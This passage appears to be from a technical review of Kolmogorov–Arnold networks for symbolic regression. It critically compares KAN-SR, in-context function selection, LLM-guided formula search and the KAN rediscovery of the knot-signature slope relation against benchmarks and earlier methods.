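KANs and MLPs were both trained on eight of the special functions. With equal numbers of parameters, the KANs were more accurate on seven. With equal computation, the two were roughly level, with KANs ahead on two functions and behind on one. MLPs generally did better on other kinds of data, including six of eight standard machine-learning datasets and all eight image datasets.

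Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs spline activations, so that the MLPs also had learned curves. The modified MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight formula tasks. This is good evidence that the accuracy came from the splines rather than from anything specific to the Kolmogorov–Arnold form. The experiment provides little evidence about readability, because they compared errors and did not try to extract formulas. An MLP with spline activations still mixes all its inputs in weighted sums before applying the curves, and those sums are a large part of what makes an MLP hard to read.

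Later work has not produced a clear winner. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites a comparison by Farea and Celebi on differential equations, in which the best type of curve (splines, sines and cosines, or bell curves) varied considerably between equations. *Singularity Formation* (2026) still claims that KANs fit functions more accurately than MLPs, but its chapter on KANs relies mostly on its author's own papers. For formulas with smooth one-variable parts, the claim seems reasonable when the networks have the same number of parameters, but it is much weaker when they use the same amount of computation or when the MLP can also use splines.

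### KAN-SR: simplify first, then fit

Instead of pruning a large network to get a formula, *KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025) first breaks the problem into smaller ones and then fits only very small KANs. The program can begin with a brute-force search over simple products and quotients. If that fails, it trains a single-layer KAN whose units either add or multiply their learned curves. The multiplying units follow *KAN 2.0* and allow one layer to form a product.

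If one layer is not enough, the program looks for simplifications as AI Feynman does, using an auxiliary network to estimate the function at new inputs. One test is for symmetries. In Newton's law of gravitation, shifting both bodies by the same distance in the same direction does not change the force, so the program can replace the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $x_1-x_2$. Doing this in all three directions reduces six coordinates to three.

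Another test looks for factors. The program holds one group of variables at its mean, then the other group, then both, and checks whether

$$f\approx\frac{f_S\,f_{\bar S}}{f_0},$$

where $f_S$ varies only the first group, $f_{\bar S}$ only the second and $f_0$ neither. For the kinetic energy $\frac12mv^2$, with means $\bar m$ and $\bar v$, the right-hand side is

$$\frac{\left(\tfrac12m\bar v^2\right)\left(\tfrac12\bar mv^2\right)}{\tfrac12\bar m\bar v^2}=\tfrac12mv^2,$$

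so the function splits and the program can search for each factor separately. A similar test, with addition and subtraction, detects sums. The program prefers symmetries to splits, because a split relies on values from the auxiliary network and so inherits its errors.

It can also transform the output. Taking the logarithm, for instance, turns the toy function into a sum that a single layer can fit.

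To name a curve, the program fits each function in its library and can choose the one with the lowest score

$$\text{score}=\text{MSE}\times5^{\Theta},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\Theta$ is a complexity that Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez set by hand for each function. Each extra unit of complexity therefore has to reduce the error to less than a fifth. Suppose a straight line has complexity 1 and a sine has complexity 3. If the sine fits with an error of $10^{-6}$, the line wins only if its error is below $2.5\times10^{-5}$. The complexities are arbitrary, as Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez admit, and they tuned them during their experiments, which may have helped the program on the benchmark.

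### Exact recovery on a harder set of equations

That benchmark is SRSD (symbolic regression for scientific discovery), which Yoshitomo Matsubara and colleagues built from 120 Feynman equations. The original Feynman data use narrow ranges, so a wrong formula can easily fit well. SRSD uses ranges that make physical sense for each variable, often spanning many orders of magnitude. A second version adds one to three irrelevant variables to each problem. The score is the share of equations recovered exactly, as checked by an algebra program.

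KAN-SR solved 58 of the 120 equations, or 53 when irrelevant variables were present. PySR, a widely used program that searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm, solved 32, or 8 with irrelevant variables. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez took the PySR results from the paper that introduced SRSD rather than running the program themselves.

The newest comparison on SRSD is in *MOSAIC-SR* (Zheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Their program uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to propose rough formulas, then improves them by local search. They did not include KAN-SR, so the table combines results from the MOSAIC-SR and KAN-SR papers. PySR, GP-GOMEA and Operon are genetic-programming systems.

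| Program | Easy (30) | Medium (40) | Hard (50) | Easy, with irrelevant variables | Medium, with irrelevant variables | Hard, with irrelevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-SR | 93.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| MOSAIC-SR | 84.7% | 55.0% | 34.8% | 74.0% | 54.5% | 31.2% |
| PySR | 60.0% | 30.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GP-GOMEA | 24.7% | 19.5% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
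| Operon | 2.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 6.4% |

KAN-SR has the highest rates on the easy and medium equations, and MOSAIC-SR is far ahead on the hard ones. Small differences between the two mean little, because each team tested its own program in its own way. The lead over PySR is too large to dismiss for that reason, though rerunning PySR with current settings might narrow it.

It is less clear how much KANs contributed. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez do not report how many equations each step solved, and the symmetry and factor tests would work with any network. They also left deeper KANs out of all their experiments, to show what the simplifications could do. They say that the program often fails when a single layer, the simplifications and the library together cannot express the true formula, which probably explains the 12% on the hard equations.

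The table also doesn't show how often a program fits the data well with the wrong formula. Zheng and colleagues report this too, counting a fit as accurate if its $R^2$ is above 0.999. On the easy equations, a genetic-programming system called SBP-GP was accurate on 87.3% and exactly right on 8.0%. On Nguyen, an older set of 12 short formulas, they used a stricter criterion, a mean squared error below a millionth of the output's variance. PySR met it on 91.7% and was exactly right on 8.3%. Both programs would look nearly perfect in a table of errors like the one for the 27 Feynman equations.

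### Noise, and a missing term

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also tested KAN-SR with random noise added to the outputs. It solved 58 of the 120 equations without noise, 46 with noise at 0.1% of the typical size of the output, 45 at 1%, and 28 at 10%. This decline is fairly gentle, given that the program has to find the exact form from data that no longer fit it exactly.

They then tried a simulated fermentation, where the program had to find how fast the biomass $X$ grows on a nutrient $S$. The true law and the formula that KAN-SR returned were

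$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\frac{30.87\,XS}{(X+121.87)(S+105.4)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dX}{dt}=\frac{0.25\,XS}{S+103.51}.$$

The second formula lacks the factor $X+121.87$, which slows growth at high biomass. The simulations started with at most 0.4 units of biomass and 90 of nutrient, and each unit of nutrient yields 0.07 of biomass, so the biomass $X$ could never exceed about 6.7. Over that range, the missing factor changes the growth rate by only about 5%. Dropping $X$ from the factor leaves $30.87/121.87$, or about 0.25, which is the constant the program found. The formula summarizes these 12 simulated runs well, but it would badly overestimate growth in a tank with 100 units of biomass.

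### The original Feynman equations today

Some programs now recover nearly all the equations in the original, easier Feynman data. *InsightSR* (2026), which uses large language models to guide the search, reports exact recovery of 95% of 100 equations. The Feynman formulas were very probably in those models' training data, so some of these recoveries may reflect memorization rather than discovery.

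Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026), in *Vitrify Exact Learning*, compared their company's program with eight open ones, including PySR but no KAN. Their program looks for a differential equation that the data satisfy and then solves it. They count a formula as correct if it agrees with the true one to about five digits, both inside the training range and for some distance beyond it. By that standard, their program recovered 108 of 120 Feynman equations from noise-free data, and the best of the others recovered 69. They could see these equations while developing the program, so the gap may overstate its advantage.

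In their results, PySR found 239 formulas that passed the test on 389 noise-free tables with a single variable, and another 42 that matched the data inside the training range but failed beyond it. Anyone who checked those 42 only against held-out points from the training range would have accepted them.

Irwin and colleagues' approach depends on clean data. On the Feynman problems in SRBench, another standard benchmark, their program solved 74.1% without noise but only 0.9% at the lowest level of added noise. AI Feynman solved 33.1% at that noise level.

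## Ten textbook equations under changed settings: how stable the recovered formula is

Most of the Feynman results so far come from one run per equation or the best of several, and the researchers could check the formula against the known law. Someone with new data cannot do that, and has little reason to believe a formula if another seed or a slightly wider network would have produced a different one. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested how much such changes matter on ten of the Feynman equations. They attribute much of the instability to the step in which the software assigns a function to each curve, and they propose two replacements for that step.

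### How naming curves one at a time goes wrong

The usual software compares each edge's curve with every function in the library and takes the best fit, regardless of the rest of the network. Sovrano and colleagues call this procedure AutoSym.

One fault is that several library functions can fit the same curve almost equally well, as in the earlier example of a slow cosine that resembles a quadratic. A slow sine can likewise resemble a straight line. The search for the constants makes this worse because it can get stuck at poor values for the right function, and a wrong function may then fit better.

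A function that fits one edge well can also be a bad choice for the network. Suppose an outer edge receives values $h$ between 0 and 1, and the software identifies its curve as $1/(1.1-h)$. At $h=1$ the output is 10. If a slightly wrong function on an inner edge raises $h$ from 1 to 1.05, the output doubles to 20, even though the inner function may have an excellent $R^2$. Sovrano and colleagues call this error propagation. An early wrong choice changes the inputs to later edges, which then have to compensate, and this can prevent the software from recovering the true formula.

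### Trying each function inside the network

Their main remedy is to judge a function by the error of the whole network, which they call in-context selection. Take their example $y=\sin(x_1)+x_2^2$, and suppose that a trained KAN still has splines on all its edges. The greedy version of the method then works as follows:

1. Pick the spline edge with the highest importance score, say the one that carries $x_1$.
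2. Save the network's parameters and replace the spline with a function from the library, say a parabola.
3. Retrain the whole network briefly and record its error on data kept apart for this purpose.
4. Restore the saved parameters and try the next function.
5. After trying the whole library, commit the function with the lowest error and go on to the next edge.

A parabola on the $x_1$ edge leaves an error that the $x_2$ edge cannot correct, because the $x_2$ edge does not receive $x_1$. The method should therefore choose the sine. It is called "greedy" because it never revisits a choice. The idea comes from matching pursuit, a signal-processing technique that builds up a signal by repeatedly adding whichever component from a fixed set helps most.

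The method requires a lot of retraining. It takes $MK\tau$ steps for $M$ edges, $K$ library functions and $\tau$ training steps per trial. Sovrano and colleagues used 25 functions and 100 steps per trial, or 2,500 steps for each edge. If ten edges survive pruning, choosing functions for them takes 25,000 steps, while the initial training took about 1,000 at their standard setting.

### Letting the network choose during training

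The second method, gated matching pursuit, tries to avoid most of these trials. It has no splines. Each edge starts as a weighted mixture of the whole library,

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{25}\pi_k\left(\alpha_k\,g_k(\beta_kx+\gamma_k)+\delta_k\right),$$

where $g_k$ is a library function, the Greek letters in the bracket are its shifts and scales, and the weights $\pi_k$ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts all of these together, so a function gains weight if it helps the network as a whole.

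Some library functions, such as $1/x^3$, can produce values so large that the other functions have little effect. The method therefore replaces each output $z$ with $s\,\operatorname{asinh}(z/s)$, where training also sets $s$. With $s=10$, an output of 1 hardly changes, while an output of 1,000 becomes about 53.

An entropy penalty pushes each edge towards a single function. Pruning helps too by cutting each edge's list to ten functions and later to five. The function with the largest weight is then selected, subject to a final greedy check against the other remaining functions. With five candidates, this check takes 500 steps per edge.

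### The test

All methods used the same 25 library functions and the same type of network, with one hidden layer of adding nodes and two multiplication nodes. The standard setting had five adding nodes, a penalty strength of 0.01, three rounds of pruning and seed 1. Sovrano and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, trying five widths from 5 to 100 nodes, four penalty strengths, three numbers of pruning rounds and three seeds. That makes 15 runs per equation for each method, but the standard setting appears four times, so only 12 are different.

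They ran AutoSym and the greedy method on spline-based KANs and on FastKAN, a variant that builds its curves from bell-shaped functions. Each network trained on up to 2,000 points. The table gives the median test error (the mean squared error on new points) as width, penalty and pruning vary. The formulas come from *AI Feynman* (2019), the paper that describes the program of the same name. The formula labelled I.34.1 here appears to be I.34.10 in that paper. In the first formula, $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $\Delta z$ are the differences between the two bodies' coordinates.

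| Equation | Formula | AutoSym, splines | AutoSym, bell curves | Greedy, splines | Greedy, bell curves | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.9.18 | $\frac{Gm_1m_2}{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2+\Delta z^2}$ | 0.0992 | 0.00105 | 0.000248 | 0.000337 | no valid run |
| I.10.7 | $\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$ | 0.0736 | 0.0452 | 0.00238 | 0.00134 | 0.0106 |
| I.12.1 | $\mu N$ | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.0331 | 0.0212 | 0.123 |
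| I.12.4 | $\frac{q}{4\pi\epsilon r^2}$ | 0.000381 | 0.000327 | 0.000141 | 0.000147 | 0.000254 |
| I.13.4 | $\frac12m(v^2+u^2+w^2)$ | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.643 | 1.02 | no valid run |
| I.34.1 | $\frac{\omega_0}{1-v/c}$ | 0.0188 | 0.0857 | 0.00272 | 0.00209 | 0.0596 |
| II.6.15a | $\frac{3}{4\pi\epsilon}\frac{pz}{r^5}\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ | 0.00258 | 0.00223 | 0.00237 | 0.00239 | no valid run |
| II.6.15b | $\frac{3}{4\pi\epsilon}\frac{p}{r^3}\cos\theta\sin\theta$ | 0.000222 | 0.000067 | 0.000216 | 0.000168 | 0.000776 |
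| II.21.32 | $\frac{q}{4\pi\epsilon r(1-v/c)}$ | 0.00113 | 0.000048 | 0.0000325 | 0.000066 | no valid run |
| II.34.29a | $\frac{qh}{4\pi m}$ | 0.000217 | 0.0000305 | 0.000672 | 0.000487 | 0.00572 |

One of the greedy versions has the lowest median on seven of the ten equations, and AutoSym with bell curves has the lowest on the other three. The greedy method beats AutoSym on nine equations with splines but on only six with bell curves, so the type of curve matters as well as the method of naming it. The greedy method's advantage over AutoSym is large and statistically clear on five equations (I.9.18, I.10.7, I.12.1, I.13.4 and I.34.1). The methods perform almost equally on II.6.15a.

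The gated method did much worse. It produced no valid run on four of the ten equations in this part of the test. On three of the other six, it had a higher median than ordinary AutoSym, and it was never the best. Sovrano and colleagues think that its weights settle slowly, so the shared schedule prunes functions that the network still needs. They suggest more training before pruning, which may well help, but they did not try it. They describe the method as competitive, which seems to overstate these results.

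These medians all come from seed 1, because Sovrano and colleagues report the effect of the seed separately, at the standard setting. The seed determines the network's starting values and the split between training and test data. On I.12.1, AutoSym's error over three seeds averaged 107, with a standard deviation of 143. For the greedy method with bell curves, the mean and standard deviation were both 0.013.

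### What the remaining error means

The largest improvement was on I.12.1, where the median error fell 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.0212. That comparison also switches from splines to bell curves. With splines throughout, the error falls to 0.0331.

I.12.1 is the law of friction, $F=\mu N$. In the original Feynman data both factors range from 1 to 5, so always guessing the average force would give a mean squared error of about 25.8. By that standard AutoSym's median formula is poor, and its average error over three seeds is far higher than that of the constant guess. The greedy method's error of 0.0212 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.999, or a typical error of 0.15 on forces that average 9.

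The median run's error of about 0.021 indicates a good fit, but the formula is not correct to within rounding. The network could have represented the product exactly with one multiplication node and linear functions. If it had found that form, further training should have pushed the error towards zero. The median run may have found a product but stopped before the constants were right, since $1.014\,\mu N$ would have the same error, or it may have found a long expression with the wrong functions. We can't tell which from the error alone.

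Small errors in the table can be misleading, because they depend on the size of the output. On I.12.4, the strength of an electric field, the best median is 0.000141. With all three inputs between 1 and 5, a constant guess already has an error of only about 0.00071. The best method thus leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and AutoSym on splines leaves more than half. This isn't because the formula is out of reach, since the network could write it as

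$$\exp(\log q-\log\epsilon-2\log r-\log 4\pi).$$

Each stage of training lasted only 200 steps, which may have been too few.

The network is probably too shallow to represent I.9.18, Newton's law of gravitation, exactly. The obvious exact version subtracts the coordinates, squares and adds the differences, and then divides, which takes more than the network's one hidden layer. Any formula the greedy method returned for this equation is presumably an approximation, however low its error.

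Older programs had already solved these equations. *AI Feynman* reports that its program recovered all ten formulas and that Eureqa, a commercial program based on genetic search, recovered six. Both found the friction law, $\mu N$, and AI Feynman needed only ten data points to do so. The law is therefore easy to find from the data but hard to extract from a KAN.

### Stable errors and stable formulas

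Sovrano and colleagues motivate their study with the worry that small changes in training lead to different laws, but they measure how much the prediction error varies. They inspected the recovered formulas only qualitatively and print none of them. Two runs can have the same error and quite different formulas, so a narrow spread of errors is only indirect evidence that the formula stays the same. The share of runs that give the same expression after simplification would be more direct evidence. Sovrano and colleagues leave measures of structural agreement, such as the overlap between the chosen functions, to future work.

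They also say that they did not give the methods equal amounts of computation. The greedy method retrains the network for thousands of steps, while AutoSym does not retrain it until all its choices are final. Some of the greedy method's gain could therefore come from retraining between replacements, regardless of which functions it picks. A useful control would choose functions by their local fit, as AutoSym does, but retrain after every replacement, for the same total number of steps as the greedy method. None of the five methods in the study does this.

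Sovrano and colleagues also put AutoSym at a disadvantage by switching off its normal preference for simple functions. They argue that complexity scores have to be set by hand and can decide a near-tie for reasons unrelated to how well the network works. Switching the preference off is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the effect of in-context selection. But the ideal curves for $\mu N$ are straight lines, and the preference might have helped AutoSym choose them over slow sines.

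Even so, the case for testing functions inside the network seems good. Most of the improvements on the five clear equations are tenfold or more, and the explanation for them makes sense. It is still unclear whether the resulting formulas are also correct more often.

### Showing the curves to a language model

The greedy method still needs someone to choose the library. *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, LLM-LEx, that needs no library. It gives a language model a plot of a one-variable function, without the underlying numbers, and prompts it for a formula with free constants. Ordinary numerical software then fits the constants and scores the result.

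A single request to the language model often fails, so the program repeats it, as in a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of 25 formulas and builds each new request from the plot and two earlier formulas, choosing better ones more often. The model proposes an improvement. The search stops after ten generations, or sooner if a formula fits well enough. A full run with GPT-4o took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents.

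Harvey and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly generated functions. In single runs, GPT-4o and Codestral, a smaller open model that ran on a laptop, each found 12 exactly. Mathematica's built-in formula finder found 8. It often returned a high-degree polynomial, which fits well but gives the reader little insight.

The language model's failures could look convincing too. For $(\sqrt x+1.44439)(\log x+\pi)$, the program returned

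$$0.757\sqrt{x+2.010}+4.027x^{0.631}+1.252\log(x-0.0017)+2.341,$$

with an error score of only about $10^{-11}$. It has the wrong structure, but between 0.1 and 5 hardly anyone would notice.

The slow sine reappeared when Harvey and colleagues added noise equal to 3% of the largest value to the line $y=x$. The program returned $2.17x-11.2\sin(0.109x)+0.053$. They point out that the linear and sine terms nearly combine into a straight line between 0.1 and 5, but at $x=20$ the formula gives about 34 instead of 20. With 1% noise, the program still found the line.

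Having no function library helps only if the model proposes the right function. Given a plot of the Bessel function $J_0$ from −3 to 3, the model built an accurate substitute from polynomials and trigonometric functions. It proposed the Bessel function only after Harvey and colleagues widened the plot to run from −10 to 10 and prompted the model to prefer special functions.

### From one curve to several variables

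For functions of several variables, Harvey and colleagues combine the program with a KAN and call the result KAN-LEx. They train and prune a KAN, run the plot-based search on each remaining edge, and combine the resulting formulas into one expression. An algebra program simplifies the expression, and numerical software refits its constants. A language model then looks for negligible terms and other simplifications, and the numerical software refits the constants again.

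On the toy function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, the edge formulas at first included a cosine with almost zero frequency alongside the sine, and a small linear term alongside the exponential. The later steps removed both and left the correct formula. For the product $xy$, with both variables between 1 and 2, the edges were two logarithms and an exponential, which the algebra program turned into $xy$. When asked for nine improvements to this already correct formula, the language model returned the same product nine times. The third example, $xy/z$, also came out exactly right.

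The product has the same form as the friction law on which the median greedy run left an error of 0.02, but this doesn't make KAN-LEx the more reliable method. Harvey and colleagues call the choice of network arguably the most important step, and they pruned each network over several rounds before naming any curves. For the toy function, they reduced a [2,4,4,1] network to [2,1,1], partly by removing a layer after noticing that some curves were almost straight. They report three successful examples, all without noise, and did not vary the seed or the settings as Sovrano and colleagues did.

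KAN-LEx also still chooses each edge's function separately, which is the weakness that in-context selection tries to address. Refitting the whole expression can correct the constants, and simplification can remove superfluous terms, but neither is likely to fix a formula with the wrong function on an important edge. Harvey and colleagues also tried the KAN approach on the one-variable functions that the plot-based search had missed, but it helped with only one, $2e^{-3x}+e^{-x}$.

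Harvey and colleagues wanted to show that a first version of their method, with about 100 lines of code, could work at all. They do not expect it to beat established programs, which have had years of development, and they compared it only with Mathematica's.

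## The knot signature: a mathematical relation found again

In the cases so far, researchers tried to recover a formula from data they had generated with it. In knot theory, a neural network helped researchers find a previously unknown relation. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used an ordinary MLP to look for a link between two kinds of knot properties, and the mathematicians on the team then proved that a link exists. Three years later, Liu and colleagues looked for the same relation with KANs.

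### Knots, signatures and slopes

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a piece of string with its ends glued together. Two loops are the same knot if one can be bent and stretched into the other without cutting. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same during such changes, so two loops with different values of an invariant must be different knots.

The signature, written $\sigma$, is an invariant that comes from algebra. To calculate it, mathematicians take a surface whose edge is the knot and record in a symmetric matrix how loops on the surface wind around each other. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. For one version of the trefoil, the simplest true knot, the matrix is

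$$\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues −1 and −3, so $\sigma=-2$. The signature of a knot is always even.

Other invariants come from geometry. For most knots, the space around the knot has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, in which lengths and volumes are also invariants. Imagine a tube around such a knot. Its surface unrolls into a flat parallelogram, which one can draw in the complex plane. One side runs along the knot and has length $\lambda$, the longitudinal translation. The other side goes once around the tube and ends at a complex number $\mu=\mu_r+i\mu_i$, the meridional translation. The slope of the knot is

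$$\text{slope}=\operatorname{Re}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)=\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}.$$

It measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle, for which $\mu_r$ and the slope are both zero.

In general, a knot's signature is roughly half its slope. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The stevedore knot has $\lambda=3.93$ and $\mu=0.72+1.02i$, so its slope is 1.83, and its signature is 0. The knot 12a52 has $\lambda=27.72$ and $\mu=-1.28+0.51i$, so its slope is −18.61, and its signature is −8. Halving the slope and rounding to the nearest even number gives the right signature for the stevedore knot, but gives −10 for 12a52.

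### From a network to a theorem

Davies and colleagues suspected that the signature was connected with hyperbolic geometry, a link nobody had made before. They chose the signature as the target partly because it is a whole number and easy to calculate for large knots. They generated about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and another million random ones from diagrams with 80 crossings. They then trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 nodes to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a chance baseline of 25%, and never wrong by more than 2.

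To find out which inputs mattered, they gave each input $x_i$ a score,

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the network's error on one knot and $\mathcal X$ is the set of knots. An input has a high score if small changes in it have a large effect on the error. Three inputs stood out: $\mu_r$, $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$. A new network that received only these three did as well as the original one.

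The scores did not show how the three quantities combine. The mathematicians plotted the signature against $\mu_r$, saw a curved relation that also depended on $\lambda$, and came up with the slope. A straight-line model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%.

Their first conjecture was that constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|<c_1\,\text{vol}+c_2,$$

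where vol is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported it, but it is false. The team found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they had built for the purpose by closing up braids.

Adding $q$ full twists to three parallel strands of a knot, all running in the same direction, shows what goes wrong. Davies and colleagues show that the slope then changes by about $-9q$ and twice the signature by about $-8q$, so the gap between them grows by about one with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. Random knots rarely have one long twisted section like this, so the problem did not show up in the large datasets.

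What they could prove is that there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|\le\frac{c\,\text{vol}}{\text{inj}^3}.$$

Here inj is the injectivity radius, roughly half the length of the shortest loop in the knot's complement that cannot shrink to a point. Heavy twisting makes it small, which raises the bound enough to allow the growing gap. The theorem does not give a value for $c$. The team's data show that it must be at least 0.234 and suggest that 0.3 may be enough. A second theorem removes the injectivity radius from the bound by adding a correction to the slope for each short closed curve that links the knot an odd number of times.

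### How much did the network contribute?

*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021), a critical review by a computer scientist at New York University, finds machine learning in only two of the project's eleven steps, although the press presented the result as a mathematical breakthrough by AI. The network showed that a relation existed, and its scores picked out three of about a dozen inputs. People chose the initial invariants, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis argues that, with so few inputs and millions of examples, conventional statistics would probably have worked as well as the network.

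That seems right, although Davis did not run such an analysis. Later results with tiny networks, described below, support him by showing that the prediction task is easy. But the relation had gone unnoticed in a well-studied field, and knowing which three numbers to plot was evidently a useful contribution, though a small one, when the mathematicians needed help.

### The same data in a KAN

Liu and colleagues gave a KAN 17 inputs, with $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$ counted separately, and one output for each of 14 possible signatures. Between them they put a single node. This [17,1,14] network has 31 edge functions and about 200 parameters. It reached 81.6% accuracy, against the 78.0% of DeepMind's MLP, to which they attribute about 300,000 parameters. (Three hidden layers of 300 nodes come to about 190,000, and Davis gives 200,000.)

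The knot data give no reason to think KANs need fewer parameters than MLPs, because the MLP in the comparison had not been tuned. Davies and colleagues only needed to know whether a relation existed, so they picked reasonable settings and left them alone. SHI Labs, a research group at Georgia Tech, took DeepMind's code, made the network smaller and trained it for longer. An MLP with 122 parameters then matched the KAN's 81.6%. The group also says that the KAN paper's comparison contained errors. In a note added later, Liu and colleagues report the group's finding that 60 parameters are enough for about 80%. They welcome this as a sign that many scientific problems need little computing power.

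The KAN is easier to inspect than an MLP, however. The software draws large edge functions darker than small ones, and the diagram showed a strong dependence on $\mu_r$, weaker dependence on $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$, and little on the other inputs. A [3,1,14] KAN with only these three inputs reached 78.2% accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore recovered the three variables without calculating separate importance scores, though an MLP user can get such scores with a few lines of code.

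### Six formulas for one signature

Finding the slope itself was harder. For this, Liu and colleagues treated the signature as an ordinary number, trained KANs of three sizes on $\mu_r$, $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$, and used software to match each learned curve to a known function. In two other approaches, they imposed a ratio. The table compares the resulting formulas with the slope. Accuracy is the share of test knots with the right signature, and $r^2$ measures how closely a formula's values follow the signature or the slope.

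| Origin of the formula | Accuracy | $r^2$ with signature | $r^2$ with slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians (the slope) | 83.1% | 0.946 | 1 |
| [3,1] KAN | 62.6% | 0.837 | 0.897 |
| [3,1,1] KAN | 71.9% | 0.871 | 0.934 |
| [3,2,1] KAN | 84.0% | 0.947 | 0.997 |
| [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% | 0.946 | 0.997 |
| One [3,1] KAN divided by another | 77.8% | 0.925 | 0.977 |

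The [3,1] KAN can only add a function of $\mu_r$, a function of $\mu_i$ and a function of $\lambda$. Its formula is close to a straight line in $\mu_r$, with small corrections. It cannot express that a larger $\lambda$ raises the slope when $\mu_r$ is positive and lowers it when $\mu_r$ is negative.

The [3,1,1] KAN does better, and its formula is

$$0.17\tan\left(1.32\,e^{-3.18(0.43\mu_r-1)^2}+0.1\,e^{-1.43(0.4\mu_i-1)^2}+0.09\,e^{-0.06(0.21\lambda-1)^2}-1.51\right).$$

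The mathematicians' formula, which is more accurate, is

$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2}.$$

It is hard to see how anyone could get a parallelogram from the tangent and the three bell curves. The formula from the [3,2,1] KAN is even longer, with a sine, a tangent, an arctangent, a cube and several exponentials, some nested inside others.

Liu and colleagues describe the three automatic formulas as a Pareto front, on which accuracy rises with length. This holds only when the formulas are compared with each other. The slope is simpler and more accurate than the two shorter formulas, so they no longer belong on the front once it is included. The longest formula stays because it is 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the slope, and a user who went by accuracy alone would choose it.

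Yet the values of that long formula follow the slope almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 0.997. The KAN had in effect learned the slope, but the slope was hard to write down. It contains a product and a quotient. Logarithms could handle both, but they can't be used here because $\mu_r$ is negative for many knots. The software therefore built a good approximation from whatever functions fitted each curve.

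To get something readable, the researchers had to supply the form. They assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another, fitted such a ratio to the trained [3,2,1] KAN, and obtained a formula that, with top and bottom divided by 4.76, reads

$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\mu_r^2+0.74\mu_i^2+0.65\mu_i}.$$

This formula clearly resembles the slope but does not recover it exactly. For the stevedore knot and 12a52 it gives 1.36 and −13.6, which are 0.74 and 0.73 times their slopes. The denominator has an extra term in $\mu_i$, and the two squares have different coefficients. In the slope those coefficients are equal, which makes the denominator the squared length of the meridian and gives the formula its geometric meaning. A mathematician might well guess that the coefficients should be equal, but that does not follow from the fit.

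Liu and colleagues call the rediscovery intuitive and convenient. That is fair for the choice of variables but generous for the formula, because they already knew the slope, and it is natural to try a ratio when the known answer is a ratio. In the conference version of their paper, they also concede that KANs do poorly on standard symbolic regression tests, ranking second to last on the GEOBENCH benchmark.

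### The real or the imaginary part?

The two projects seem to disagree about which part of $\mu$ matters more. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepMind's scores pointed mainly to $\mu_i$, whereas their own KAN relied mainly on $\mu_r$. To test this, they trained networks on one part at a time and got 65.0% accuracy with $\mu_r$ and 43.8% with $\mu_i$. Dividing one KAN by another also gave a formula that used only $\mu_r$ and $\lambda$, although $\mu_i$ was available.

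The accuracy differs because the mirror image of a knot has the opposite signature and the opposite $\mu_r$, but the same $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$. So $\mu_i$ cannot distinguish a signature of 4 from one of −4. Telling them apart requires the sign of $\mu_r$, which KnotInfo, a standard online table of knots, leaves out.

DeepMind's scores may still be correct, because they measure how much the network's output changes when an input changes slightly, not how much one could predict from that input alone. For the stevedore knot, the slope changes by about 0.82 per unit of $\mu_r$ and by about −2.39 per unit of $\mu_i$. By this measure $\mu_i$ matters nearly three times as much, even though the sign of the slope depends entirely on $\mu_r$. The network used rescaled inputs, so these figures are not its actual scores, but they show how the two rankings can differ. Davies and colleagues say that the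 first relation they noticed was between the signature and $\mu_r$.

Wolff, Eilers and Jiang (2025), in *CVKAN*, avoid the question by building a KAN whose edge functions take complex numbers, so that $\mu$ enters as a single input. On about 240,000 knots, a small complex-valued network reached 94.4% accuracy, and the best real-valued KAN reached 93.8%. Both have thousands of parameters rather than hundreds. A smaller version's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5% when Wolff and colleagues kept only the three most important inputs, and to 30.0% when they removed those three, not far above the chance level in the DeepMind experiment.

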